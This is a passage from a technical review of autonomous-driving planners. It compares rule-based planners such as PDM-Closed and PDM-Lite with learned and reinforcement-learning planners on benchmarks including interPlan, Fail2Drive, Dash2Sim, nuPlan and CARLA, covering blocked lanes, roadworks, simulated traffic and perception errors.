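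Shortcuts can also involve other objects. For *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built pairs of routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Each pair has one route with a familiar scene and another with the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar change. On routes where trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the learned planner PlanT 2.0 scored 69.5 percent lower than on the matching familiar routes. It receives exact object positions, so perception cannot be the cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that training had fitted the planner to the sizes and positions of obstacles in its training data. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, correctly detected a vehicle across the road in one such scene and still planned to drive at full speed.

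### Rare scenes in an average loss

Training minimises the policy's average error over all examples, and rare scenes contribute little to that average. Suppose blocked lanes make up 0.03 percent of the examples and the policy's error there is ten times its usual error. Blocked lanes then contribute about 0.3 percent of the total error. Halving the error in them would lower the average by about 0.15 percent, as would a barely noticeable improvement in following an empty lane.

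Average collision rates can also lead engineers to reject a design change that helps in less common scenes. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-based policy to recognise the map as well, its collision rate in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent. But its rate on straight roads rose, and because turns were only 13 percent of the test scenes, the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 percent.

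A similar imbalance affects policies that choose among candidate paths. Yao and colleagues point out that most of the thousands of candidates are obviously bad, and these easy cases dominate training. The network gets little training in distinguishing a path that just clears the van from one that clips its mirror. To address this, they train their second decoder only on the 256 best candidates.

They also found that only 18 percent of the human paths in NAVSIM turn by more than 30 degrees. To create more turns, they join neighbouring camera views into a panorama, crop it as if the car had rotated, and rotate the human path to match. This produces new viewing angles, but it cannot produce a crash site if the recordings contain none.

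### Failures that simple rules might avoid

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) says that end-to-end models can be brittle in common situations that are easy for humans "and even rule-based systems". Its example is DiffusionDrive, which starts from a few typical paths with random noise added and uses a network to refine them in two steps. DiffusionDrive averaged 88.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM but scored zero in 653 of 12,146 scenes, or 5.4 percent. A zero means the path hit another road user, left the road or went in a badly wrong direction. Compounding errors explain few, if any, of these failures, because NAVSIM tests each plan from a position that a human driver reached.

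DriveSafer changes DiffusionDrive in two ways. During training, it adds penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and changing acceleration abruptly. During driving, it makes variants of the network's top-ranked path, with 5 percent changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre. It adds the second- and third-ranked paths, checks all these paths against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and outputs the safest.

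The number of zero scores fell from 653 to 340. Failures to stay on the road fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for 294 of the 313 fewer zeros. DriveSafer has a map for keeping the car on the road, while DiffusionDrive plans from its cameras and laser scanner, so some of the gain may come from the extra input.

Sural and Rajkumar did not run a rule-based planner on these scenes, so their claim that simple rules would have avoided the failures is untested there. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* compares the two kinds of planner on another benchmark. UniAD's learned planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenes, while a hand-written planner using the same perception did so in 13.

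### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between the situations human drivers get into and those the policy gets into, because the policy drives throughout its training. If it drifts towards the van, it practises steering back.

The reward needs care. Roach, an earlier planner for CARLA, earned reward partly for matching a speed set by hand-written rules. Jaeger and colleagues, the developers of *CaRL*, observed that some policies trained this way learned to wait at green lights, because standing at the next red light brought a steady reward. Their own planner has a simpler formula:

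reward = route completed in this step × soft penalties − final penalty

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the policy scores nothing more. The whole route is worth 100 points, and a policy that waits behind the van forever gets none of the remaining points.

This reward gives less guidance at each step, and it initially worked worse than Roach's. It overtook Roach's once each update drew on more simulated driving, which made training on a large scale practical. Increasing the experience from 10 million to 300 million simulator steps raised CaRL's driving score on a set of CARLA routes from 31 to 64 out of 100. That run took a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. For nuPlan, the developers used 500 million steps and obtained these scores on Val14:

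| Planner | How it plans | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |

When the surrounding cars react, the two imitation planners lose 7 to 8.5 points and CaRL loses 0.7. We would expect this if practicing in the situations its own driving creates makes a policy more robust. CaRL's other published pair of scores, 93.9 and 93.1, puts it ahead of PDM-Closed instead of behind, but the gap is less than two points with either pair.

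These results provide little evidence about rare scenes. In CARLA, CaRL was trained and tested on the same seven types of scenario, and Val14 is mostly everyday driving. A policy can train on a crash site only if someone has built one in the simulator, with other road users who behave plausibly. Training still maximises an average, so rare scenes need extra weight here too. CaRL receives an overhead view drawn from exact positions, and its developers have not yet shown that it can drive a real car.

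### Cues and objects that no engineer listed

The argument for using a learned policy in rare scenes is that nobody can write a rule for every one. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for CARLA, outscored CaRL by 73 to 64 on the CARLA routes, but it receives the type of each upcoming scenario from the simulator, which no car on a public road does, and applies special rules written for some of those types. A policy that learns from images could respond to open van doors or a police officer's gesture without anyone having defined either.

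Pretraining may help a policy handle objects that are missing from its driving data. A network trained on images and text from the internet has probably processed many pictures of hay bales and deer before it is trained to drive. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) attributes the adoption of vision-language models in driving to their scene understanding and broad world knowledge. It adds that training still relies mainly on fixed recordings, which leaves the problem of compounding errors unsolved.

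So far, the tests give this argument limited support. Across the seven learned models in *Fail2Drive*, success rates fell by an average of 22.8 percent on unfamiliar routes. SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model, had the best combined score among camera-based and laser-based systems on familiar routes, but its score fell 23 percent on unfamiliar ones, from 80.9 to 62.2. TransFuser++, which has no language model, dropped 16.5 percent and finished higher, at 67.5. Orion, which has a language model, dropped only 8 percent, but from a low score of 52.5.

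Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that such pretraining alone does not necessarily help. The models also differ in sensors and design, so a firmer answer would require testing the same policy with and without pretraining.

In one scene, a wall across the road had a full-size picture of a road on it. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and correctly identified a vehicle there, then drove into the wall. Recognising what was in the image was not enough to work out where the car could go.

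*ROSE-Drive* (2026) later raised SimLingo's average driving score over familiar and unfamiliar routes from 77.2 to 87.3 by adding a system that selects driving tasks from current observations. But its developers had already extended that system to *Fail2Drive*'s conditions, so those scenes were probably no longer new to it.

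## Which planners get past blocked lanes when perception is perfect?

Most of the models in *Fail2Drive* drive from their own sensors, so a crash there may come from a misread image or a bad choice of path. Two other tests give every planner perfect perception, so they test only its choice of path. One is interPlan, the set of 80 edited nuPlan scenes, and the other rebuilds real American roadworks from dashcam video. PDM-Closed outscores every purely learned planner in both, but it rarely gets past a completely blocked lane.

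### How interPlan builds its scenes

Hallgarten and colleagues first looked for hard scenes in existing recordings by picking out the 51 Val14 scenes in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 20 of these, the simulation caused the low score because the car started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight more, the simulated traffic did something dangerous, such as running a red light. Another 13 were basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line. The remaining ten were six collisions with pedestrians and four during merges, none of which involved a blocked lane.

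They therefore edited nuPlan scenes by hand or with simple rules, keeping the car's recorded starting position and speed but changing what lay ahead of it. Each type has ten scenes.

| Scene type | What the edit adds | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | A parked vehicle that leaves some room | Shift sideways and pass |
| Overtake | A parked vehicle that blocks the lane | Pass through the oncoming lane |
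| Construction zone | Cones across the lane | Go round the closed part |
| Accident site | Crashed vehicles with overlapping boxes | Go round them, using the oncoming lane |
| Jaywalkers | Pedestrians who step out as the car approaches, for example at a bus stop | Stop and let them cross |
| Lane change in low, medium or high traffic | A destination in another lane, and cars at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart | Merge, in some scenes several times |

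All planners were tested zero-shot. The learned ones were trained on nuPlan's ordinary drives but on none of the edited scenes. They could not have learned these scenes by imitation, because there are no recordings of humans driving through a crash site that exists only in the simulator.

As in the van example, a car that stays stuck behind an obstacle scores zero. InterPlan penalizes using the oncoming lane except in overtakes and at accident sites, so the penalty still applies in construction zones. In the lane-change scenes, the weighted average also includes the share of required lane changes that the car completes.

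### Scores by type of scene

Hallgarten and colleagues tested three rule-based and five learned planners. The rule-based planners are IDM, PDM-Closed, and IDM with MOBIL, a rule that allows a lane change when the surrounding traffic makes it safe. Among the learned planners, GC-PGP and Urban Driver output waypoints directly, DTPP applies a learned cost function to paths from a separate generator, and GameFormer predicts how road users will respond to one another.

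| Planner | Overall | Nudge | Overtake | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Lane changes (low / medium / high traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 74 | 9 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 62 / 62 / 62 |
| IDM (rules) | 31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 61 / 61 / 61 |
| IDM with MOBIL (rules) | 31 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 66 | 71 / 21 / 70 |
| DTPP (learned) | 25 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 40 / 36 / 34 |
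| PDM-Open (learned) | 25 | 36 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 56 | 29 / 29 / 26 |
| GameFormer (learned) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 / 20 / 21 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 / 16 / 44 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 29 / 0 |

As its design suggests, PDM-Closed passes the vehicles it can clear by shifting one metre sideways and stops behind the rest. It averaged 74 over ten scenes with a parked vehicle, and since no scene can score more than 100, it must have passed the vehicle in at least eight. Its score of 9 for overtaking comes from a single scene, the easiest of the ten, which had no oncoming traffic. It stops at accident sites and stays there.

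The sideways shift also explains most of PDM-Closed's lead over IDM. PDM-Closed is 11 points ahead overall, and about nine of those points come from the ten nudging scenes.

All three rule-based planners score higher overall than all five learned ones, but the order changes in the 40 scenes with an obstacle in the lane. In those scenes, PDM-Closed averages 25, PDM-Open 14, DTPP about 12, IDM with MOBIL 5, and IDM zero. IDM's overall score of 31 comes entirely from stopping for pedestrians and staying in its lane when it should have changed lanes.

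PDM-Open's rank suggests that the scores may mean little, because it receives no information about the parked vehicles it passes. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute its one successful overtake to a failure to follow a curve in the centre line, which happened to take it past the obstacle. Some of its 36 points for nudging probably came from similar luck.

In the 30 scenes that remain without the nudging scenes, the obstacle closes the lane, and DTPP averages 12, PDM-Closed 9, and PDM-Open and IDM with MOBIL 7 each. One more successful scene would add about three points, so these planners are practically level. All of them fail in most scenes. Only DTPP got past any crash site, and in one of those scenes it changed lanes before reaching the stationary cars.

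The two planners that output waypoints directly had the lowest scores, which Hallgarten and colleagues take as a sign that such planners perform badly when scenes differ even slightly from their training data. DTPP, like PDM-Closed, chooses among paths that a car can drive. The scores are some evidence for this interpretation, but the planners also differ in training method, network and age, and PDM-Open outputs waypoints too.

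### How to read the lane-change scores

PDM-Closed scored 62 in the lane-change scenes and IDM scored 61, though neither reached the target lane in any of the 30 scenes. Neither score changes with traffic density, which suggests that a car gets about 61 just for driving smoothly and safely in the wrong lane. These scenes make up three-eighths of the benchmark, so they contribute 23 of PDM-Closed's 42 points.

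IDM with MOBIL reached the target lane in 52 percent of the scenes, more often than any other planner, but collided in 20 percent. Some of these collisions happened because the simulator's controller made the car swing from side to side while merging, and others because the planner wrongly predicted that a car approaching from behind would brake. DTPP reached the target lane in 33 percent of scenes and collided in 7 percent. Urban Driver left the road in 70 percent.

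The paper's text and table do not fully agree. The text says PDM-Closed outperformed all other methods in the lane-change scenes, but in the table IDM with MOBIL scores 71 in low traffic and 70 in high traffic. The text also calls PDM-Closed the best in construction zones, but the table gives it a score of 18, against 21 for IDM with MOBIL. That three-point gap amounts to less than a third of one scene, which is too little to call either planner better in construction zones.

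IDM with MOBIL scored 71, 21 and 70 as traffic increased. The low score in medium traffic has no obvious explanation, but with only ten scenes per type, and a collision setting a scene's score to zero, a few unlucky merges can produce a dip this large. Any single score in the table could be skewed in the same way. The drop from everyday driving to interPlan is much too large to be noise for every planner. PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, DTPP from 73 to 25, and Urban Driver from 50 to 4.

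Ghosh and colleagues argue that benchmarks of this kind partly measure the design limits of PDM-Closed, since many of the scenes need only a lane change, which PDM-Closed does not make. Their planner RAD, which adds lane changes, does much better than PDM-Closed on interPlan. So does a version of PDM-Closed in which a language model chooses the manoeuvre.

### Newer learned planners

The five learned planners in the 2024 test were weak by current standards. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) introduces Flow Planner, a network that turns random noise into a path step by step. The paper tests Flow Planner and three other imitation planners on a larger, 335-scene version of interPlan.

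| Planner | Overall | Going round obstacles | Jaywalkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Planner | 62 | 73 | 44 |
| PLUTO, without hand-written checks | 58 | 72 | 25 |
| Diffusion Planner | 53 | 60 | 26 |
| PlanTF | 48 | 49 | 34 |

All four networks learned from nuPlan's ordinary drives, which contain nothing like these scenes. In one obstacle scene, Flow Planner drives round crashed vehicles. A planner that usually got stuck could not score 60 to 73, so these networks can go round obstacles they never met in training. Even the best of them does badly with jaywalkers.

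Flow Planner's 62 and PDM-Closed's 42 do not show that learning has overtaken rules, because the scenes differ and the paper does not report PDM-Closed on the larger set. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses InterPlan-LongTail, which could be confused with the official InterPlan because it also has 80 scenes, but it combines ten starting situations with eight templates. The paper reports those results separately from the official InterPlan scores and from a further version called InterPlan10.

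More of the usual training data does not seem to be enough by itself. STR2, a planner built on a very large network, leads on Val14 after its developers enlarged both the network and its training data. According to *SAH-Drive* (2025), STR2 is only slightly better than PDM-Closed on interPlan, because nuPlan has few rare scenes to learn from. Flow Planner's gains came mostly from changes to the network. A plain version trained on the same data scored 41, and the full design scored 62.

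### Real roadworks from dashcam videos

InterPlan's obstacles are realistic guesses, whereas *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) uses roadworks that people drove through. The team, which shares members with RAD's developers, started from 4,375 dashcam videos of American work zones. For each video, software reconstructed the car's path and the positions of the vehicles, cones, barriers and signs around it. It matched the video to street-level photographs with known coordinates to fix the scale and location. The reconstruction worked for 4,244 videos from 17 cities, and the resulting collection is called ROADWork4D.

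A reconstruction can contain errors that make a scene impossible to drive, such as a phantom cone in the middle of the open lane. The group therefore replayed each human driver's path in the nuPlan simulator and kept only scenes in which that path scored above 90. Of the 2,201 scenes that passed, 512 make up the test set, and each test lasts 15 seconds. The planners receive the reconstructed positions and a map, and the simulator grades their driving against the same positions, so an error in the reconstruction cannot make a planner misjudge where a cone is.

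The learned planners had trained on a million nuPlan samples and had no training on work zones. With replayed traffic, the results were:

| Planner | Score | Scenes with a collision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 2.2% | Stops or hardly advances |
| PLUTO (learned) | 32.7 | 10.5% | Gets further, but drives uncomfortably |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 51.8% | Drives on and hits something |
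| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 4.3% | Makes very little progress |

Only a hybrid version of PLUTO scored higher than PDM-Closed, with 57.5.

PlanTF and Diffusion Planner have similarly poor scores for different reasons. PlanTF rarely hits anything because it covers little ground, but a car that makes less than 20 percent of the human driver's progress scores zero in nuPlan. Diffusion Planner keeps moving and collides in more than half of the scenes. At a site in Chicago, it steered into the coned-off area towards a parked truck, while PDM-Closed barely moved. In Charlotte, a lifting platform blocked the way, and the human driver used the oncoming lane to get around it. PDM-Closed stopped behind the cones, and Diffusion Planner went into the wrong lane.

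PDM-Closed's score therefore does not show that it gets through work zones. This test keeps nuPlan's ordinary scoring, which gave 0.81 to the car that waited behind the van. PDM-Closed and PlanTF would both probably lose many of their points under interPlan's rule. It is fairer to say that PDM-Closed fails safely far more often than Diffusion Planner.

Ghosh and colleagues also removed all moving road users, leaving only the map and the stationary work-zone objects. Scores did not rise sharply, so most of the difficulty lies in the layout of the site rather than in other traffic. PDM-Closed went from 53.0 to 56.4, Diffusion Planner from 24.0 to 32.2 and PlanTF from 17.7 to 18.3, while PLUTO fell from 32.7 to 31.0. Diffusion Planner still collided in 35.7 percent of scenes.

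#### Leaving the recorded lanes

Cones often move traffic out of its usual lane, but the map shows only the permanent road, so a planner could drive down a closed lane without leaving the mapped road. To catch this, Ghosh and colleagues' main scores are based on a rule that only the lanes the human driver used, and their connecting segments, are drivable. A car that leaves them scores zero for the scene. They also report scores under a more lenient rule that every mapped lane is drivable.

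| Planner | Score, recorded lanes only | Score, all mapped lanes | Scenes in which the car left the permitted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 53.0 | 57.4 | 27.3% → 9.4% |
| PLUTO (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 23.4% → 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | 24.0 | 30.9 | 30.9% → 9.2% |
| PlanTF | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.0% → 5.3% |

All four planners do better under the lenient rule. PLUTO gains the most, which cuts PDM-Closed's lead over it from 20 points to 14. Both planners take lane centre lines as input. Ghosh and colleagues think this helps in normal driving but hurts where cones lead traffic away from those lines.

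The strict rule penalizes a car for taking a safe route that differs from the human driver's, and the lenient rule does not count entering a lane closed by workers as leaving the road. A correct score would presumably lie between the two, and PDM-Closed leads the purely learned planners under both rules.

#### Two reasons for caution about the gap

The scene selection may favour PDM-Closed. The group dropped any scene in which the human driver's path scored 90 or less, and they acknowledge that nuPlan's rules penalise human drivers for braking hard, steering sharply or crossing into an oncoming lane, even when the cones leave no other way through. The test set therefore probably has too few sites where a car must use the oncoming lane, which is where PDM-Closed is weakest, although some remain, such as the one in Charlotte.

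The learned planners also trained on a different kind of map from the one they were tested on. Their training used nuPlan's detailed maps, whereas ROADWork4D uses OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain and which often lacks lane widths and the shape of the kerb at junctions. PDM-Closed needs centre lines from OpenStreetMap, so errors in the map hurt it too, but it isn't trained and so has no such mismatch. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the map rather than the roadworks. Testing the same planners on ordinary streets with OpenStreetMap would show how much.

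### Does the simulated traffic favour rule-based planners?

Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that IDM traffic may favour the IDM planner. The same objection applies to PDM-Closed and to interPlan, which also uses IDM for its background traffic, as *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) notes. Hallgarten and colleagues varied this traffic somewhat by making some cars assertive, so that they brake only once the planner's car is completely in their lane.

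IDM traffic could distort a ranking in two ways. An IDM car ignores a car signalling to merge from the next lane, then brakes hard once that car has moved in, which makes the traffic easy to exploit. *CaRL* also points out that planners that learn by imitation train on recorded traffic that does not react, and have trouble adapting to IDM cars.

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) tested the objection by replacing the IDM cars with SMART, a network trained on recorded traffic. Every half-second, SMART uses the current scene and the past second of movement to predict each vehicle's next short movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. Over eight seconds, its average error relative to the real cars' movements was 0.75 metres, against 9.6 for IDM. The study then ran 13 planners, and the human drivers' recorded paths, in both kinds of traffic.

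Replacing IDM traffic with more realistic traffic barely changed the ranking on Val14. PDM-Closed fell from 93 to 89, and the IDM planner stayed at 77. Planners trained by imitation lost more, about five points on average. Diffusion Planner, the best of them, fell from 83 to 78. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that the learned planners had benefited more from IDM's cautious driving. CaRL, trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 93 to 90 and took first place by a point.

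#### Harder scenes give a less tidy answer

The results are different on Test14-hard, a set of about 280 nuPlan scenes. To build it, researchers ran PDM-Closed on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 lowest-scoring scenes of each type. In the table, the figures for replayed traffic come from the Flow Planner paper, those for IDM and SMART traffic from Hagedorn and colleagues, and those in the last column from *nuPlan-R*, which uses a different learned traffic model.

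| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic | SMART traffic | nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 56 | 62 | 55 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed | 65 | 76 | 74 | 67 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 70 | 59 | 58 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 76 | 68 | 63 | Not tested |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | Not tested | 85 | 82 | Not tested |
| Human driver's recorded path | 86 | 69 | 64 | 86 |

The objection has some merit here, because PDM-Closed trails both imitation planners in replayed traffic but leads both in IDM traffic, and IDM beats PlanTF only when the other cars also run on IDM. Hagedorn and colleagues write that rule-based and hybrid methods still outperform all the imitation planners in SMART traffic. Their results support this for PDM-Closed but not for IDM, which scores below both PlanTF and Diffusion Planner.

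PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 16 points with SMART but trails it by 6 in *nuPlan-R*, although both tests use learned traffic models. The human drivers' paths are the same in both tests but score 64 in one and 86 in the other, so the two models must produce quite different traffic. In *nuPlan-R*, the human score and the order of the planners match those for replayed traffic. One possible reason is that its cars leave gaps at about the same times as the real ones did, which would help any planner that has learned human timing. Tests with realistic traffic will not settle the ranking on these scenes until someone runs more planners with both models.

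Test14-hard is also biased against PDM-Closed, because it consists of the scenes in which PDM-Closed did worst. On scenes not selected for difficulty, PDM-Closed beats PlanTF in both kinds of learned traffic, by 89 to 72 on Val14 with SMART and by 91 to 85 on a random set in *nuPlan-R*.

#### Lane changes in learned traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues also reran interPlan's 30 lane-change scenes. In heavy traffic, PDM-Closed's score fell from 62 to 46 when SMART replaced IDM as the model for the surrounding traffic, and the IDM planner's score fell from 63 to 53. Several learned planners fell much further: DTPP from 73 to 24, CaRL from 66 to 29, and GC-PGP from 61 to zero. Diffusion Planner improved, but only from 16 to 27. Hagedorn and colleagues describe the rule-based planners as failing more gracefully, for example by staying in their lane. That is safer when there is no gap, but PDM-Closed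 and IDM would also stay in their lane when there was a gap, because they cannot change lanes at all.

In lighter traffic, some learned planners did better with SMART, whose cars respond to vehicles in the next lane. CaRL's score rose from 63 to 69, the highest in low traffic, while PDM-Closed's was almost unchanged at 62.

These figures come from ten scenes per density and have not replicated well. DTPP scored 65, 66 and 73 in this paper's runs with IDM cars, but 40, 36 and 34 in the original interPlan test. The original test also included assertive cars, which may explain part of the difference.

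#### Obstacles that do not move

The traffic model matters less for blocked lanes, because cones stay still in every simulator. In the work-zone test without moving road users, PDM-Closed scored 56 and the purely learned planners scored 18 to 32. IDM traffic cannot have produced that gap, because the test had none. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced replayed traffic with IDM traffic, the learned planners PLUTO and Diffusion Planner gained 7.6 and 7.3 points, while PDM-Closed gained 0.7.

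The overtaking scenes in interPlan are an exception because the car has to judge whether an oncoming driver will slow down. Hagedorn and colleagues reran only the lane changes, so they did not test how planners would handle the van with more realistic oncoming traffic.

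## Does the ranking hold when the system must drive from its own sensors?

In interPlan and the reconstructed work zones, every planner received an exact list of the objects around it. A car on the road has to build that list from camera images and laser returns, and a rule-based planner relies entirely on it. If perception misses a cone or an unfamiliar object, PDM-Closed drives as though the road were clear there. End-to-end policies also miss objects, and those errors lower their scores in sensor-based tests. A rule-based planner tested on privileged input makes no such errors because it is given the exact list.

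### Five systems in one simulator

Atasever, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-driving cars*, a study from the University of Southern California, ran five systems in CARLA on routes with 17 types of difficult scene. CARLA grades each route with a driving score:

driving score = percentage of the route completed × product of the penalties

Wang and colleagues give the penalty multipliers as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Suppose the parked van stands halfway along a route. A car that hits the van and then finishes the route scores 60, while a car that waits behind it forever scores 50. nuPlan reverses this order, giving 0 for the crash and 0.81 out of 1 for the wait. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) also criticises how the driving score can rank an agent that forces its way past.

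| System | Input | All 17 scene types | Seven obstacle types |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite (rules) | Map and exact positions | 54.3 | 33.2 |
| InterFuser (end-to-end, with a rule-based safety module) | Cameras and laser scanner | 23.8 | 9.4 |
| TCP (end-to-end) | Camera | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| MTR+MPC (learned forecasts, then an optimiser) | Map and road users' recent tracks | 11.9 | 6.9 |
| TransFuser++ (end-to-end) | Cameras and laser scanner | 7.1 | 2.1 |

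PDM-Lite wins easily, but it has two advantages that no car on a public road would have. It has access to the simulator's true state, and its developer wrote in detours for the benchmark's four types of obstacle. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* that the planner shifts the route towards the next lane along the stretch where such an obstacle will appear. It therefore has a path round the van before the car gets there.

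The rest of PDM-Lite is simpler than PDM-Closed. It considers one path and one speed, while PDM-Closed compares 15 candidates. IDM proposes the speed, and the planner simulates the car at that speed alongside two-second forecasts for everyone else. If the car's bounding box would overlap another vehicle's, the planner sets the target speed to zero.

Exact positions alone do not explain the win, because MTR+MPC also gets its map and tracks from the simulator and scored only 11.9. Atasever and colleagues attribute that low score to its cautious constraints and to a forecasting network trained on Waymo's data, which look different from CARLA's.

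The scores for individual obstacles are less one-sided than the average:

| Scene | PDM-Lite | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle, with oncoming traffic | 63.1 | 6.7 (TCP) |
| Roadworks | 42.8 | 5.5 (MTR+MPC) |
| Roadworks, with oncoming traffic | 13.6 | 7.8 (TransFuser++) |
| Car door opening, with oncoming traffic | 24.1 | 2.3 (TCP) |
| Crash site | 22.5 | 53.3 (InterFuser) |
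| Hazard at the side of the lane | 8.0 | 20.8 (MTR+MPC) |

InterFuser scored 53.3 at crash sites by completing 53.3 percent of the distance with no infractions. A car that stopped behind the wreck and stayed there would get the same score, so the result is probably not a success.

PDM-Lite and TCP scored almost the same on three older sets of CARLA routes, at 70.2 and 70.0. PDM-Lite has a large lead only on the newer scenes, and the end-to-end systems probably had little or no training on those. Atasever and colleagues chose systems with published weights, and in 2024 Zimmerlin and colleagues knew of no imitation-based system for this version of the benchmark. When Zimmerlin's team trained TransFuser++ on these kinds of scenes, it scored 85 on short routes that covered 36 scene types in a town it had never driven in.

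PDM-Lite scored 99 on the same short routes, far above its 54 in the California study. It needs no training, so the two studies must also differ in something besides training. Zimmerlin and colleagues left out the penalty for driving too slowly, which may explain part of the difference. I trust the order of the systems in the California results more than the size of the gaps between them.

### A modular stack with its own perception

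A fairer test would make the rules work from real perception output. Huawei did this in 2023 with Kyber-E2E, which won that year's CARLA challenge in the track that allowed maps. Despite its name, Kyber-E2E is a modular stack. In *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture*, Zhang, Elmahgiubi and colleagues describe a planner that uses hand-written rules to decide whether to follow, pass or change lane. It then scores 132 candidate paths with a formula whose weights they fitted to recorded human driving.

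They replaced parts of the perception system with the simulator's true values and measured the effect over 20 long routes.

| What the planner received | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact positions | 27.3 | 87% |
| Exact positions, but the system had to track objects over time itself | 11.8 | 82% |
| Exact positions, but only within 32 metres | 7.8 | 76% |
| Its own perception, with exact traffic lights and signs | 6.2 | 31% |
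| Its own perception | 2.0 | 39% |

The same planner lost 93 percent of its score when it had to rely on its own perception. The drop in score makes the driving look worse than it was, because the penalties multiply over a long route. Its rate of collisions with other vehicles rose by a factor of 2.4, while its score fell by a factor of 14.

The 32-metre limit is the range of Kyber-E2E's main object detector, and it matters most in scenes like the one with the van. To pass through the oncoming lane, the planner needs a gap of 40 metres, plus the distance an oncoming car travels in five seconds, plus the length of the obstacle. For a six-metre van and a car approaching at 15 m/s, the gap is 40 + 75 + 6 = 121 metres, which the detector cannot confirm. Kyber-E2E also has a radar for distant objects, but Zhang and colleagues still name the lack of long-range information as the reason the planner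 does badly when it has to use the oncoming lane.

Perception errors also made the car stop unnecessarily. In bad weather, the system sometimes mistook a green light for a red one and waited indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues write that their planner depended more on accurate perception as they added rules.

On the challenge's secret test routes, where every entry drove from sensors, the end-to-end systems scored higher. Zimmerlin and colleagues list 5.6 for TransFuser++ and 6.9 for CarLLaVA, which builds on a vision-language model, against 3.5 for Kyber-E2E. This is weak evidence against rules, because the end-to-end entries came a year later and could learn from PDM-Lite's driving, which was not available in 2023. Scores for identical entries also varied by more than a point between runs.

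The scores also reflect tactics. Because penalties multiply, a system that often makes mistakes scores higher if it stops early. On one set of long routes, TransFuser++ scored 1.0 when it kept driving and 5.1 when its developers made it stop after a little over a kilometre.

The comparison is cleaner when both planners use the same perception. In the test described earlier, both used UniAD's, and the hand-written planner hit a standing car less than half as often as UniAD's learned planner. So rules can still do better with imperfect perception, at least when the obstacle is an ordinary car that the network has learned to detect.

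### PDM-Lite as a teacher

Human driving in a simulator is expensive to collect, so researchers let a privileged planner, which is given exact positions, do the driving and train an end-to-end model to copy it from camera and laser data. Many of the systems that compete with PDM-Lite in CARLA were therefore trained to copy it, and the gap between their scores and PDM-Lite's shows how much performance is lost when a system must rely on sensors instead of exact positions.

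| Test | PDM-Lite | Its student TransFuser++ |
|---|---|---|
| Short routes with one scene each, in an unfamiliar town | 99 | 85 |
| Bench2Drive, 220 short routes with one scene each | 97.0 | 84.2 |
| Long routes with about 100 scenes each, in an unfamiliar town | 40.2 | 1.1 |

Scores collapse on long routes mostly because the losses from each scene multiply. A planner that keeps 99 percent of its score in each scene has 100 × 0.99^100 ≈ 37 left after a hundred scenes, close to PDM-Lite's actual score of 40. A planner that keeps 85 percent per scene has almost nothing left after the same hundred scenes.

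One of the failures of the student, TransFuser++, is at roadworks with oncoming traffic. The car waits for a gap and moves into the oncoming lane. While the cones are in the camera image, it plans to return to its own lane. Once it is alongside the roadworks and the cones leave the image, it plans to stay in the oncoming lane, often until it hits someone, even though its laser scanner still detects the cones.

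A planner that drives well can also produce poor training data. By default, PDM-Lite slows for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked vehicle, because it has the pedestrian's exact position. The student model is therefore trained to brake when the pedestrian is barely visible in its image. Zimmerlin and colleagues made PDM-Lite brake later and harder, when the pedestrian was plainly visible. Students trained on the adjusted planner hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the planner's own collision rate did not change.

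*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) changes PDM-Lite so that it ignores road users outside the student's camera view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across traffic. With the same network and the same amount of data, the student's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of about two kilometres each, but by only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive. Changing how the student receives its route and enlarging the data set then raised its Bench2Drive score to 95.

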